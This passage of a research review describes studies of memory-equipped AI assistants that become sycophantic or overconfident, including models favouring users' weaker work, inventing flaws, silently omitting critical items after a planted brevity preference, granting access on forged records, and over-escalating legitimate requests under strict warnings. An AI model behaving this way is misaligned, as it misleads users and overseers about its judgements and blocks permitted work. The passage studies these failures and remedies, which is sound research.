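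In another of its tasks, the user's past preference conflicts with objective evidence, much as the stored accusation conflicts with the bank statement. A user's favourite laptop may, for example, have worse specifications than another laptop. With a memory system called A-Mem, Qwen3-8B received both the preference and the evidence every time, yet chose correctly in only 26 per cent of cases. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 83 per cent of the time with A-Mem and 60 per cent of the time with the full conversation. So selective retrieval sometimes helps, but with another system, SuperMemory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

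Asking the model "Are you sure?" usually made its answers worse on MemSyco-Bench's tasks. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the full conversation, a reminder to be careful with memory raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on tasks where memory conflicted with evidence. However, the reminder lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the user's preferences.

Users do not always announce that something has changed. The woman might mention that she and her partner have opened a second shop together, which suggests that she trusts him again. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can make this kind of inference about preferences. Each of 25 models receives about six months of conversation, during which a life event changes what the user wants, and must pick the most suitable of five replies. Because the models receive the conversation history itself, a memory system's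 extraction step can't cause a wrong choice. An outdated accusation is probably harder to handle than an outdated preference, since the user's renewed trust does not establish what the partner did.

*MemTrapBench* (2026) examines a related failure, in which a model notices that the situation has changed but still reasons from its earlier assumptions. On one set of tasks, accuracy was 92 per cent without memory, 94 per cent with harmless memories and 31 per cent with memories designed to mislead. The benchmark keeps only cases where this failure occurred, so the 31 per cent figure exaggerates how common it is. Harmless memories did not lower accuracy, so extra text alone was not the problem.

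### Harmless requests that affect later judgements

A memory can make an assistant more agreeable even if it contains no false belief. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users describe a painful event, such as losing a pet or a job, and ask for kindness instead of advice. Five Claude models wrote notes about these conversations, then judged mathematical solutions, arguments and poems in later sessions with the notes in the prompt.

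The notes made every model more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 52.5 to 84 per cent. The effect on mathematics was smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3 per cent of incorrect solutions, up from 22 per cent. On flawed proofs from mathematical olympiads, only two of the five models gave significantly higher grades. Overall, the notes significantly shifted judgements in the user's favour in 14 of 20 comparisons.

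The researchers also tested the opposite request, in which users asked for criticism because uncritical feedback had hurt them, for instance by letting errors through before an exam. With notes from these conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60.5 per cent of sound arguments, compared with about 1 per cent without the notes. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, did so in 53.9 per cent. There were only 40 sound arguments, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. An assistant that remembers a request for criticism may invent faults, so teaching assistants to disagree more would not necessarily make them more accurate.

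In many of the notes, a request about one situation had become a general rule. About 48 per cent of the notes on kindness and 92 per cent of those on criticism contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. But better notes might not be enough. In separate experiments on whether agents ask permission before risky actions, Liang and colleagues found that models also overgeneralised from the original transcripts, though usually less than from notes.

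Stored preferences can also affect what an assistant leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines stored preferences for short answers, which can come from the user, the model's own inference or text planted on a web page. With a planted preference for brief answers without warnings, Gemini omitted a critical item in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent after reading the same page without the planted line. GLM's rate rose from 11 to 34 per cent. The answers almost never mentioned the omission. An assistant with such a preference could leave out the bank statement even if it did not agree that the partner is a thief.

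### Telling overconfidence from deference

Whether a study can distinguish overconfidence from deference depends largely on what its memories contain.

| Study | What the memory contains | What extra agreement may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, on personal advice | A general profile, with nothing about the quarrel | Deference |
| Hu and colleagues, on factual errors | The user's history, while the error is in the question | Mainly deference |
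| Liang and colleagues, on kindness | A request about how to treat the user | Deference |
| Bensal and colleagues | The user's misconception or moral principle | Either |
| Mao and colleagues | A claim that the assistant chose to save | Either |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Beliefs, identity or claimed expertise | Either |
| Xiang and colleagues, on factual questions | A familiar but misleading association | Mainly overconfidence |

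The factual questions in MemSyco-Bench come closest to isolating overconfidence. If a model remembers that a user likes a city and then wrongly names it as the country's capital, it has treated the memory as evidence for something the memory does not support. The model is not deferring to the user's opinion, because the user never said the city was the capital.

PASB tries to score the two failures separately, by rating whether an answer sides with the user and whether it treats the claim as fact. For most models, the two scores were within a few points of each other, as with GPT-5.5 in Hermes-Agent, which scored 79.4 and 81.1 per cent. Either the failures usually occur together or the model that graded the answers couldn't tell them apart. The decluttering guide looks more like overconfidence, since its reader was a client who had never expressed a view.

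The remedies also provide some evidence about the cause. In PASB, telling MiniMax-M3 to treat every note as unverified reduced reliance on the claim from 36.3 to 27.8 per cent in Hermes-Agent, more than editing the notes did. Because this instruction concerned the quality of the evidence and did not mention pleasing the user, its effect suggests that overconfidence was part of the problem. But the model may simply have stopped using its notes. The warning that Bensal and colleagues added to Mem0 is harder to interpret because it combined a caution that memories might be wrong, which addresses overconfidence, with an instruction to answer as a neutral observer, which addresses deference. The result therefore does not show which part helped.

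A more direct test would keep the stored claim the same and compare what the assistant tells the user with what it tells an accountant who has no stake in the quarrel. Overconfidence in the claim would affect both answers, and a source grade might correct it by showing that the claim rests on one low balance. A source grade would not correct the effect of the kindness notes, which would deserve a good grade because users know best how they want an assistant to treat them.

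## Whether models discount copies when told where reports come from

A source grade can help an assistant only if its language model takes the grade into account. An intelligence officer learns what a grade such as B2 means and can call a colleague to ask about it, while a model gets only a few extra words next to the claim. It may ignore those words, overreact to them or weigh them sensibly. To judge their effect, we first need to know how models treat copies without any warning.

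### Three reprints of one story

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. Because the people were invented, the models could rely only on the news reports in the prompt, which came from invented outlets. The table gives the percentage of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports and a one-source note |
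|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Without a report, no model accepted more than 1 per cent of the claims. Two extra copies of a report greatly increased the acceptance rates of Llama 3.2 and phi4, both small enough to run on a personal computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could raise its rate only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64 to 76 per cent was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words.

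Different wording can be a sign of separate reporting, but it can just as well come from a single rewritten story, and memory systems constantly reword users' remarks.

The models' mistake was to become more confident because of copies. Accepting a false claim was not in itself a mistake, because the models had no way to tell false claims from true ones and accepted both at nearly the same rates. Nor did the mistake arise from forcing the models to choose between true and false. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it accepted 33 per cent of the claims after one report and 96 per cent after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11 to 59 per cent.

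Acceptance depended on the number of outlets as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent. If this carries over to memory, five remarks all labelled as the user's may do less harm than five unlabelled entries. More copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten copies, it fell to 44 per cent for Llama 3.2 and to 50 per cent for phi4, partly because phi4 sometimes ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

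Copies had a weaker effect on claims that contradicted the model's prior knowledge. Three copies raised acceptance of such claims from 7 to 24 per cent for phi4 and from 6 to 16 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an assistant has no prior knowledge of a user's business partner, so the results for invented people are the closer comparison.

### Repetition and the division into records

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and first demonstrated it in 1977. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues found the same effect in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer available.

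In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models and found that the effect of repetition depends on the model. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five feeds, all containing the same statement among other posts. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Gemma-3-4b and Qwen2.5-7B gave repeated statements truth ratings about one point higher, while Llama-3.1-8B rated them only 0.1 higher. GPT-5-nano showed no significant change.

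Qwen2.5-7B also rated repeated statements as more important, by an even larger margin, so it seems to favour familiar statements in general. The experiment compared five appearances with none, so a single appearance might account for much of the effect. That would be worse for assistants, because even one stored entry puts the claim in the prompt.

How a system divides text into records can affect how much support a model finds for a claim, even if the content stays the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) split material that should have counted as one contribution into several. This added 10 to 33 percentage points of support, depending on the model and setting. Wrongly merging separate contributions removed 9 to 32 points. A memory system could therefore exaggerate an accusation by storing it as two entries, or lose real evidence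 by merging entries that should stay separate.

### Notes that name the single source

Metales and colleagues also added a note to the copies that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79 per cent of the claims when given three copies and 20 per cent when given ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none.

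An acceptance rate of zero looks like an overreaction, because three copies of a story should count for about as much as one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a single report 64 per cent of the time. With the note, it also rejected true claims about invented people. But much of this came from forcing the model to either accept or reject each claim. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89 per cent of claims after a single report with no note. These rates are close, as they should be. An assistant can usually say that it doesn't know, so it may handle such notes better than the forced-choice result suggests.

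For some models, a table listing each report's outlet and original source worked better than the note. The table did not tell the models what to do with this information. Acceptance fell to 49 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 per cent for Llama 3.2, but remained at 88 per cent for phi4.

The researchers then tested notes that were, or might have been, wrong. Telling models that identical copies were independent did not significantly increase any model's acceptance. When a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100 to 36 per cent, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4 were hardly affected. Metales and colleagues point out that this caution protects a system from lies but can also block true news. Similarly, an assistant could lose its best evidence if it wrongly labelled the accountant's report as a copy of the user's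 accusation.

Removing copies before the model sees them also helps models that ignore notes. In a simulated news stream, each lie had one original report and ten copies, and software showed the model only one report from each group of copies it detected. The share of lies accepted fell from 57 to 33 per cent for phi4, from 56 to 35 for Llama 3.2, from 75 to 65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63 to 47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

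This remedy depends on recognising the copies. The software compared wording, so it caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Even a small miss rate is a serious problem for rules that only count sources, because a single missed copy looks like a second source. A rule that accepted any claim from two apparently separate groups let in 57 per cent of the copied lies, which is also the chance of missing at least one of ten copies when the software catches 92 per cent of them.

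### Knowing that two reports share an origin

Models can often identify when reports share an origin if asked directly, but they may not use that information when they weigh the evidence.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical research, where one clinical trial often leads to several papers. One claim was that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The model first received the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then had two more papers to add, a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial called ARISE.

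When asked which paper was independent of the first, GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when it assessed the evidence in separate conversations, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same thing happened with treatments for asthma and kidney disease. In all 45 control attempts, the model recognised that an exact repeat, or no new report at all, added nothing. A second paper from the same trial is harder to judge because it contains something new, such as a longer follow-up, without adding a second trial.

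Telling GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence by trial fixed the problem. On two further medical topics, it wrongly credited the second paper in four of five attempts without the instruction and in none with it. It continued to credit the independent trials. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the instruction. The five attempts repeated the same prompt, so Krishna and colleagues have shown that this failure occurs on a handful of topics but not how common it is.

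*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found a similar gap across twelve models and more than ten million trials. The researchers separately measured whether a model could solve a problem, whether it could check a proposed answer, and whether it adopted that answer. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

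Their explanation starts from the model's initial beliefs, before it sees the proposal. In simplified form, for the odds of one answer against another,

log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + e

where *w* is the weight that the model gives to its initial view and *e* is the push from the new evidence. For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, *w* is 1. On arithmetic problems, the researchers measured values between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially favours the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, by 100 to 1 over 137. With a *w* of 0.4, those odds shrink to about 6 to 1 before the model has given any weight to a faulty calculator that reports 137. A fairly weak push is then enough to change its answer.

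This also explains why the same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one, which has a better initial answer to lose. Kawada and Kellis found that models gave more weight to their initial view when a proposal came from a user than when the same proposal came from a tool. If a model treats a stored memory like a tool's output, the memory could be more persuasive than the user's remark it came from, although the researchers did not test memories.

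### Track records and separate roots

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) is the closest test of an Admiralty-style grade. The researchers gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They swapped these track records and measured how far the models' choices changed, in percentage points. In a separate comparison, they varied whether reports came from one original record or from several. The first change corresponds roughly to the reliability letter, and the second to the independence that a credibility grade of 1 requires.

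| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the track records | Effect of separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |

All six models could almost always say which source had the better record. GPT-6 Sol then followed that source every time, while Qwen3.8-27B made the same choices whichever source had the better record. GPT-5.4 responded mainly to whether the reports had separate origins.

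A model's response also depends on how the evidence is arranged. In a simpler test with two speakers, giving each speaker a separate evidence root changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points instead of 1. In the same test, Qwen3.5-27B discounted copies when the scenario made their lineage explicit. Repeating a report changed its choices by only 2 points and having another speaker pass on that report changed them by 6, while a separate root changed them by 59.

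Zhang and colleagues then tried to get three Qwen models to use the information they were given. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of swapping track records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a ledger added little, but also stating a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 and 65 points, respectively.

Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, hardly responded to track records under any prompt. The rule did make it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins, raising that effect from 36 to 58 points. These results suggest that "B2" alone would be a poor label for many models. The prompt should also explain what the grade means for the decision, and a developer should test the letter and the number separately.

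### Confident wording and named sources

Kwon also tested what makes a stored claim persuasive, again using Alice, the fictional employee whose access a model had to decide on. Kwon put the false claim that Alice was an administrator directly in the prompt and varied its source and how certain it sounded. The five models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

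Stating the false claim plainly led every model to wrongly grant 81 per cent of requests, essentially all those the claim would have justified. Attributing the claim to a user made almost no difference for four models, but reduced the figure to 47 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Attributing it to a forged "system of record" left all five at 81 per cent. The word "probably" had a much larger effect, reducing the figure to zero for both Claude models and to between 24 and 40 per cent for the others.

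Kwon reversed the test by making Alice an administrator while the prompt confidently stated that she was not. Three models refused all her legitimate requests, so the models were not simply inclined to say yes.

Some hedges did not work. The word "reportedly" left the figure at 81 per cent for four models and reduced it only to 68 per cent for Llama. In their explanations, GPT-4o mini and Llama treated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually noted that nobody had verified the claim, then granted access anyway. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5 per cent of requests when the wording marked the claim as hearsay.

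Kwon's conclusion that models respond to confidence and not to source goes a little too far. The phrase "A user states" gives a reader no particular reason for doubt, and nobody can detect a well-forged system of record from the text alone. Track records, however, had large effects on some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Information about a source seems to help more when it includes a reason to trust or doubt the source than when it only names the source.

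### Warnings and a second source

Kwon also kept the confident statement but labelled it as unverified. Without the label, every model wrongly granted 77 per cent of access requests. With it, the figure fell to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 71 per cent for Llama. It stayed at 77 per cent for GPT-4o mini and Qwen.

The results differed when the claim came from a memory that Mem0 had written. The label reduced wrongful access from 72 to 32 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but only to 52 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A label that works well with one model and one type of record may therefore fail when either changes. A label can also do harm when the memory is correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 escalated 74 per cent of such requests instead of deciding them, while Qwen escalated none.

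A stronger warning told the models that the record was unreliable, that they must not trust it, and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. This eliminated wrongful access for all five models, but they also escalated every request when the record was correct, because they had no other information to use. An assistant with a similar instruction might stop repeating the accusation about the business partner, but it might also refuse to use a remembered food allergy.

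Access to a second source solved the problem. When Kwon gave three of the models an authoritative directory that listed Alice's true access level, they made every decision correctly without escalating any, even without a warning about the memory. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most models, including those that had ignored track records, answered almost perfectly once a trusted record settled the disputed question.

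The directory, however, was reliable by design and contained the answer to the exact question the model had to decide. The bank statement about the business partner is only partial evidence, so an assistant can't replace the accusation with it and has to decide how much weight to give each.

### When counting once makes answers worse

Most of these experiments show whether a model changes its answer but not how much it should. Shao and colleagues designed a test in which they could calculate the correct probability for every possible pattern of reports. As in their calculations of what copies are worth, two sources each sent three reports, and each report was right 65 per cent of the time. The prompt gave the model the starting probability, how the reports arose, how dependent they were, and which ones shared a source.

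Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each answered 2,976 of these questions, 744 at each of four levels of dependence. They answered once without special instructions and once with a count-once instruction, which told them to use only the earliest report from each source.

Suppose two sources give three reports each, all six agree, and the starting probability is 0.5. If the reports are independent, all six should count, and the correct probability is 0.976. Counting only one report from each source gives 0.775. But if each source has repeated one report three times, 0.775 is correct and 0.976 is far too high.

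Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were each within 0.001 of the correct probability on all but one or two of the 2,976 questions. With the instruction, both followed the rule on every question, including those where it gives the wrong probability. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Dependence | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the instruction | Haiku 5.5, without it | Haiku 5.5, with it |
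|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave repeated agreement too much weight at every level. The instruction corrected this when the reports were nearly copies, but led the model to give agreement too little weight when they were mostly independent.

GPT-6 Luna behaved differently. Without the instruction, it often repeated the starting probability and ignored the reports, rather than overcounting them. With independent reports, the instruction made it use them a little more and reduced its typical error from 28 to 25 points. It still matched the rule on only 165 of 744 questions, and in 164 of those the rule gave the starting probability. On the 415 questions where the rule gave any other answer, it matched once. Following the rule even partly helped because the original answers were so poor. Following it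 completely would have reduced the error further, to 21 points.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which explained that a copy adds nothing but that different reports from one source may add something, depending on how they arose. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped less than the count-once instruction where correction was most needed. When the reports were exact copies, it improved Claude Haiku 5.5 less than a tenth as much as that instruction did.

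The differences between models may partly reflect how much they could work out before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could reason first, but the researchers had switched reasoning off for the other two. Claude Haiku 5.5 could still write out its calculations. In a later run on 998 questions, its exact answers fell from 375 to 75 when the prompt told it not to write them out.

In another later run, the researchers described dependence only in words and withheld some of the numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol still took dependence into account, but only 319 and 435 of their 998 answers matched the probability based on full information, and they could hardly have matched it more often without the missing numbers. A personal assistant would always lack such numbers, since nobody can tell it that a user's suspicions are right 65 per cent of the time.

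### What a written grade can do in different models

A written grade often has no effect on the smallest models. Notes about shared origins did little to help Llama 3.2 and phi4, and an explicit instruction to group evidence did not help Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B. A lineage table had some effect on Llama 3.2, so text can sometimes help. But with models of this size, it is safer for the memory system to remove known copies before passing reports to the model.

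Many larger models interpret a grade correctly but don't give it much weight. A clear rule can get them to give it more, as it did for GPT-5.5 with clinical trials and the two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models with track records. Size alone poorly predicts which information a model will use, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable source perfectly but differed greatly in how much they relied on it.

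The strongest models in these tests can combine the evidence well if the prompt describes it accurately. The greater danger with these models is a bad rule, not an ignored one, because they may follow it exactly. It is probably better to tell such a model that all seven reports about the partner come from one low balance than to tell it to count each user only once, because that rule would also discard the invoice the user mentions in a sixth chat.

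None of these tests examines a belief that a user has repeated about their own life and wants the assistant to share. Most use invented people, artificial puzzles or decisions about access, and the medical study uses published trials. They therefore cannot show whether a grade still works when the model is inclined to defer to the user.

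## Training models to respond only to new evidence

A developer can explain in the prompt how to treat copied reports, but some models ignore the explanation, and others follow the prompt's rule exactly even when it is a bad one. Developers can also train the model to handle copies correctly without being reminded. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They give a model several versions of the same small case, some with repeats and some with new evidence, and penalise it when its belief changes by the wrong amount between versions.

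### When two transcripts contain the same evidence

Each version is a short transcript with a yes-or-no question, a starting probability, each source's record of past measurements, and a numbered list of reports. Each report cites any earlier report it came from and states whether its author measured something or only passed on what they had read. Huang and colleagues use "relay" to mean a report that only passes on earlier evidence.

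In one example, the starting probability that a valve is open is 0.65. Ava, who has been right eight times and wrong twice, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and also records that the valve is open, without measuring anything. The transcript then contains two reports that share one evidence root, Ava's check.

Let E(T) be the set of distinct evidence roots in transcript T that bear on the question. Two transcripts T and T′ contain the same evidence when

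E(T) = E(T′)

A set contains each member only once, so Cleo's relay leaves E(T) unchanged. Mathematicians call the result of grouping equivalent items a quotient, which gives the method its name.

Transcripts with the same roots, starting probability and records have the same correct answer. To calculate it, Huang and colleagues treat each source's reliability as uncertain, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before anyone looks at the record. If a source has been right *c* times and wrong *w* times, its first report in a transcript multiplies the odds by

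(c + 1) / (w + 1)

Ava's measurement multiplies the odds by 9/3, or 3, which raises the probability from 0.65 to 0.85. A second measurement by her with the same result would multiply the odds by only 2.5, because both measurements depend on the same uncertain reliability.

### Repeats and new evidence, two by two

Suppose Dara, who has been right six times and wrong three times, also finds the valve open. Her report multiplies the odds by 7/4, or 1.75. The table gives the correct belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, with the probability in brackets. Dara's report adds 0.56 on this scale.

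| | Ava's report only | Ava's and Dara's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Without Cleo's relay | 1.72 (0.85) | 2.28 (0.91) |
| With Cleo's relay | 1.72 (0.85) | 2.28 (0.91) |

LQET trains a model to make the two rows match and to add the right amount when moving from left to right. The model's belief is its score z(T), the log-odds it gives to "YES" over "NO" as the next word. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, has four parts:

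L = L_task + 4 L_inv + 2 L_update + L_order

- L_task compares the model's probability with the correct one on seven versions, using cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for probabilities.
- L_inv penalises any change in score when the evidence is the same. It covers four comparisons: adding relays, adding relays when there is also a new root, adding a single copy, and adding a measurement that is irrelevant to the question.
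- L_update penalises the wrong change when a new root arrives. One comparison adds the root after relays, and two add it after another new root.
- L_order penalises a change in score when two new reports swap places.

The last three parts use the same penalty for an error *u*. The penalty is u²/2 when |u| is at most 0.25 and 0.25(|u| − 0.125) when |u| is larger, so a few large errors can't dominate training. Each part is an average over its comparisons.

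A model might give the correct scores without Cleo's relay, but 2.72 with the relay and 2.82 with both the relay and Dara's report. The relay raises its score by 1.00 without Dara's report and by 0.54 with it, for penalties of 0.219 and 0.104. After the relay, Dara's report adds only 0.10 instead of 0.56, and this error of 0.46 has a penalty of 0.084. L_inv averages four comparisons and has a weight of 4, so each of its penalties counts in full. L_update averages three and has a weight of 2, so its penalty counts for two-thirds. Together, these errors add about 0.38 to the loss. L_task doesn't penalize them because it covers only versions without relays, where this model is right.

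The model could avoid the relay penalties by giving 1.72 in all four cells, but it would then ignore Dara, which L_update and L_task both penalise. Only the scores in the table satisfy every part of the loss.

### What the trained models learned

Huang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 such families of transcripts. They compared LQET with training on L_task alone and ran each method three times per model. The main test used 800 families that differed from the training data in one of five ways, such as new subjects or more complicated lineage. A separate test added eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's own previous probability.

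| Measure | Qwen3-4B, L_task only | Qwen3-4B, LQET | Phi-4-mini, L_task only | Phi-4-mini, LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in responding to new evidence | 0.682 | 0.401 | 0.746 | 0.414 |
| Drift after eight relays | 1.012 | 0.088 | 1.108 | 0.118 |
| Share of the correct gap between new report and copy | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

LQET reduced the error in responding to new evidence by 41 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 44 per cent for Phi-4-mini, and reduced drift by 91 and 89 per cent respectively. Without any new evidence, a drift of 1.012 would move a belief from 50 to 73 per cent, while a drift of 0.088 would move it only to 52 per cent.

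A model could also avoid drift by never updating. To rule this out, the researchers compared two reports with the same author and outcome, one declaring a new measurement and the other relaying an old one. The table's last row shows how much of the correct difference between the two reports appeared in the model's scores, where 1 is ideal. Models trained with L_task alone treated the relayed report almost exactly like a new measurement. Models trained with LQET showed most of the correct difference and responded to new measurements about as accurately as before.

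However, the comparison unfairly favours LQET because none of the seven versions in L_task contains a relay, so training on L_task alone never included one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods used different versions. A fairer baseline would also train on the relay versions with their correct probabilities, and might close much of the gap without the comparisons between transcripts.

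In a smaller study with one run of Qwen3-4B, teaching the model to ignore repeats did not by itself teach it to respond properly to new evidence that came after them. Training with only L_task and L_inv kept drift down to 0.098, but the error in responding to new evidence was 0.586. Adding L_update, along with the versions it needs, reduced that error to 0.411.

LQET also helped much less when the starting probabilities and source records were new. It reduced the error in responding to new evidence by only 11 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 14 per cent for Phi-4-mini, compared with 69 to 92 per cent on the other four types of change. The models' probabilities also became slightly less accurate in this case. The new records included sources with no history and sources that had usually been wrong.

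### A simulated user who repeats the model

In another test, a confident model prompted more repetition from a simulated user, who started with a trust level of 0.2 or 0.8. In each of three rounds, the model added one report to the transcript and the user added between one and three relays, none of which contained new evidence. The number of relays depended on the model's confidence and the user's trust, and trust moved towards the model's confidence after each answer. If the model was 95 per cent sure, for example, the trusting user would add three relays and the distrustful user would add two.

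After the three rounds, Qwen3-4B's score had drifted by an average of 1.33 when trained with L_task alone and 0.38 when trained with LQET. Phi-4-mini's score had drifted by an average of 1.10 and 0.10, respectively. The models trained with LQET also received about 14 to 18 per cent fewer relays, because they stayed less confident.

This is close to what happens when an assistant repeats a suspicion and the user brings it back as her own. But the simulated user followed a fixed formula and always passed the claim on with a correct citation. A real user might argue, add a detail or forget where she got the idea.

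### Perfect lineage and small models

Every transcript includes complete and correct lineage. Huang and colleagues wrote a simple program that reads the same 16,800 prompts and calculates the right answer for every one. A memory system with records this tidy could use such a program and give the model the result. Training would be more useful for messy text, but the researchers did not test messy text or transcripts with missing or false lineage. False labels may mislead a model more once it has learned to rely on lineage.

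The questions all have yes-or-no answers, and the score measures a preference between two words. A model could have the right score and still write a paragraph that makes the claim sound certain. Both models are also small. Shao and colleagues found that much stronger models could already calculate almost exact probabilities when the prompt supplied all the numbers. LQET may therefore matter most for cheaper models, or when a strong model has information about a shared origin but doesn't use it.

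### Training against sycophancy directly

Nobody in these transcripts wants the model to agree with them, so LQET addresses overconfidence and not deference. Other training methods target deference.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from the stage of training that rewards replies people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this stage makes a model more sycophantic when agreeable replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models throughout their training and found that sycophancy was usually well established before that stage. Both findings can be right, since a later stage can amplify an existing tendency.

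Companies have reported large reductions in sycophancy after training against it. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5 (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. Anthropic created artificial training conversations about relationships, a subject on which Claude had been sycophantic in a quarter of conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on that subject and improved on others too. The models in each comparison differed in other ways, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

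Consistency training resembles the part of LQET that keeps scores fixed. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user said they preferred a wrong one. This training raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B resisted the wrong suggestion from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0 to 89.2 per cent, but its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3 to 89.1 per cent.

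This works for exam questions because the user's preference doesn't affect the correct answer. But what a user says about her business partner is evidence about whether he is hiding money, so a model shouldn't learn to answer as if she had said nothing. Irpan and colleagues warn that trained models might learn to ignore too much.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to LQET by separately rewarding a model for giving the same answer however hard the user presses and for giving a different answer when the evidence changes. For each question, the researchers wrote two passages of evidence supporting opposite answers and combined them with three levels of pressure, such as a claim to be an expert. On a separate benchmark, five trained models gave in to a wrong suggestion about 16 to 17 percentage points less often. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 71.5 to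 55.0 per cent.

Unlike LQET, this method has no exact target for how far a belief should move. Its standard is the answer the model gives without pressure, so a model that is overconfident without pressure can stay that way. It also failed to reduce sycophancy when the model had to challenge the premise of a question. For example, a user who suspects her partner is hiding money might ask how to confront them about it, which treats the suspicion as fact.

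### Transfer to beliefs held in memory

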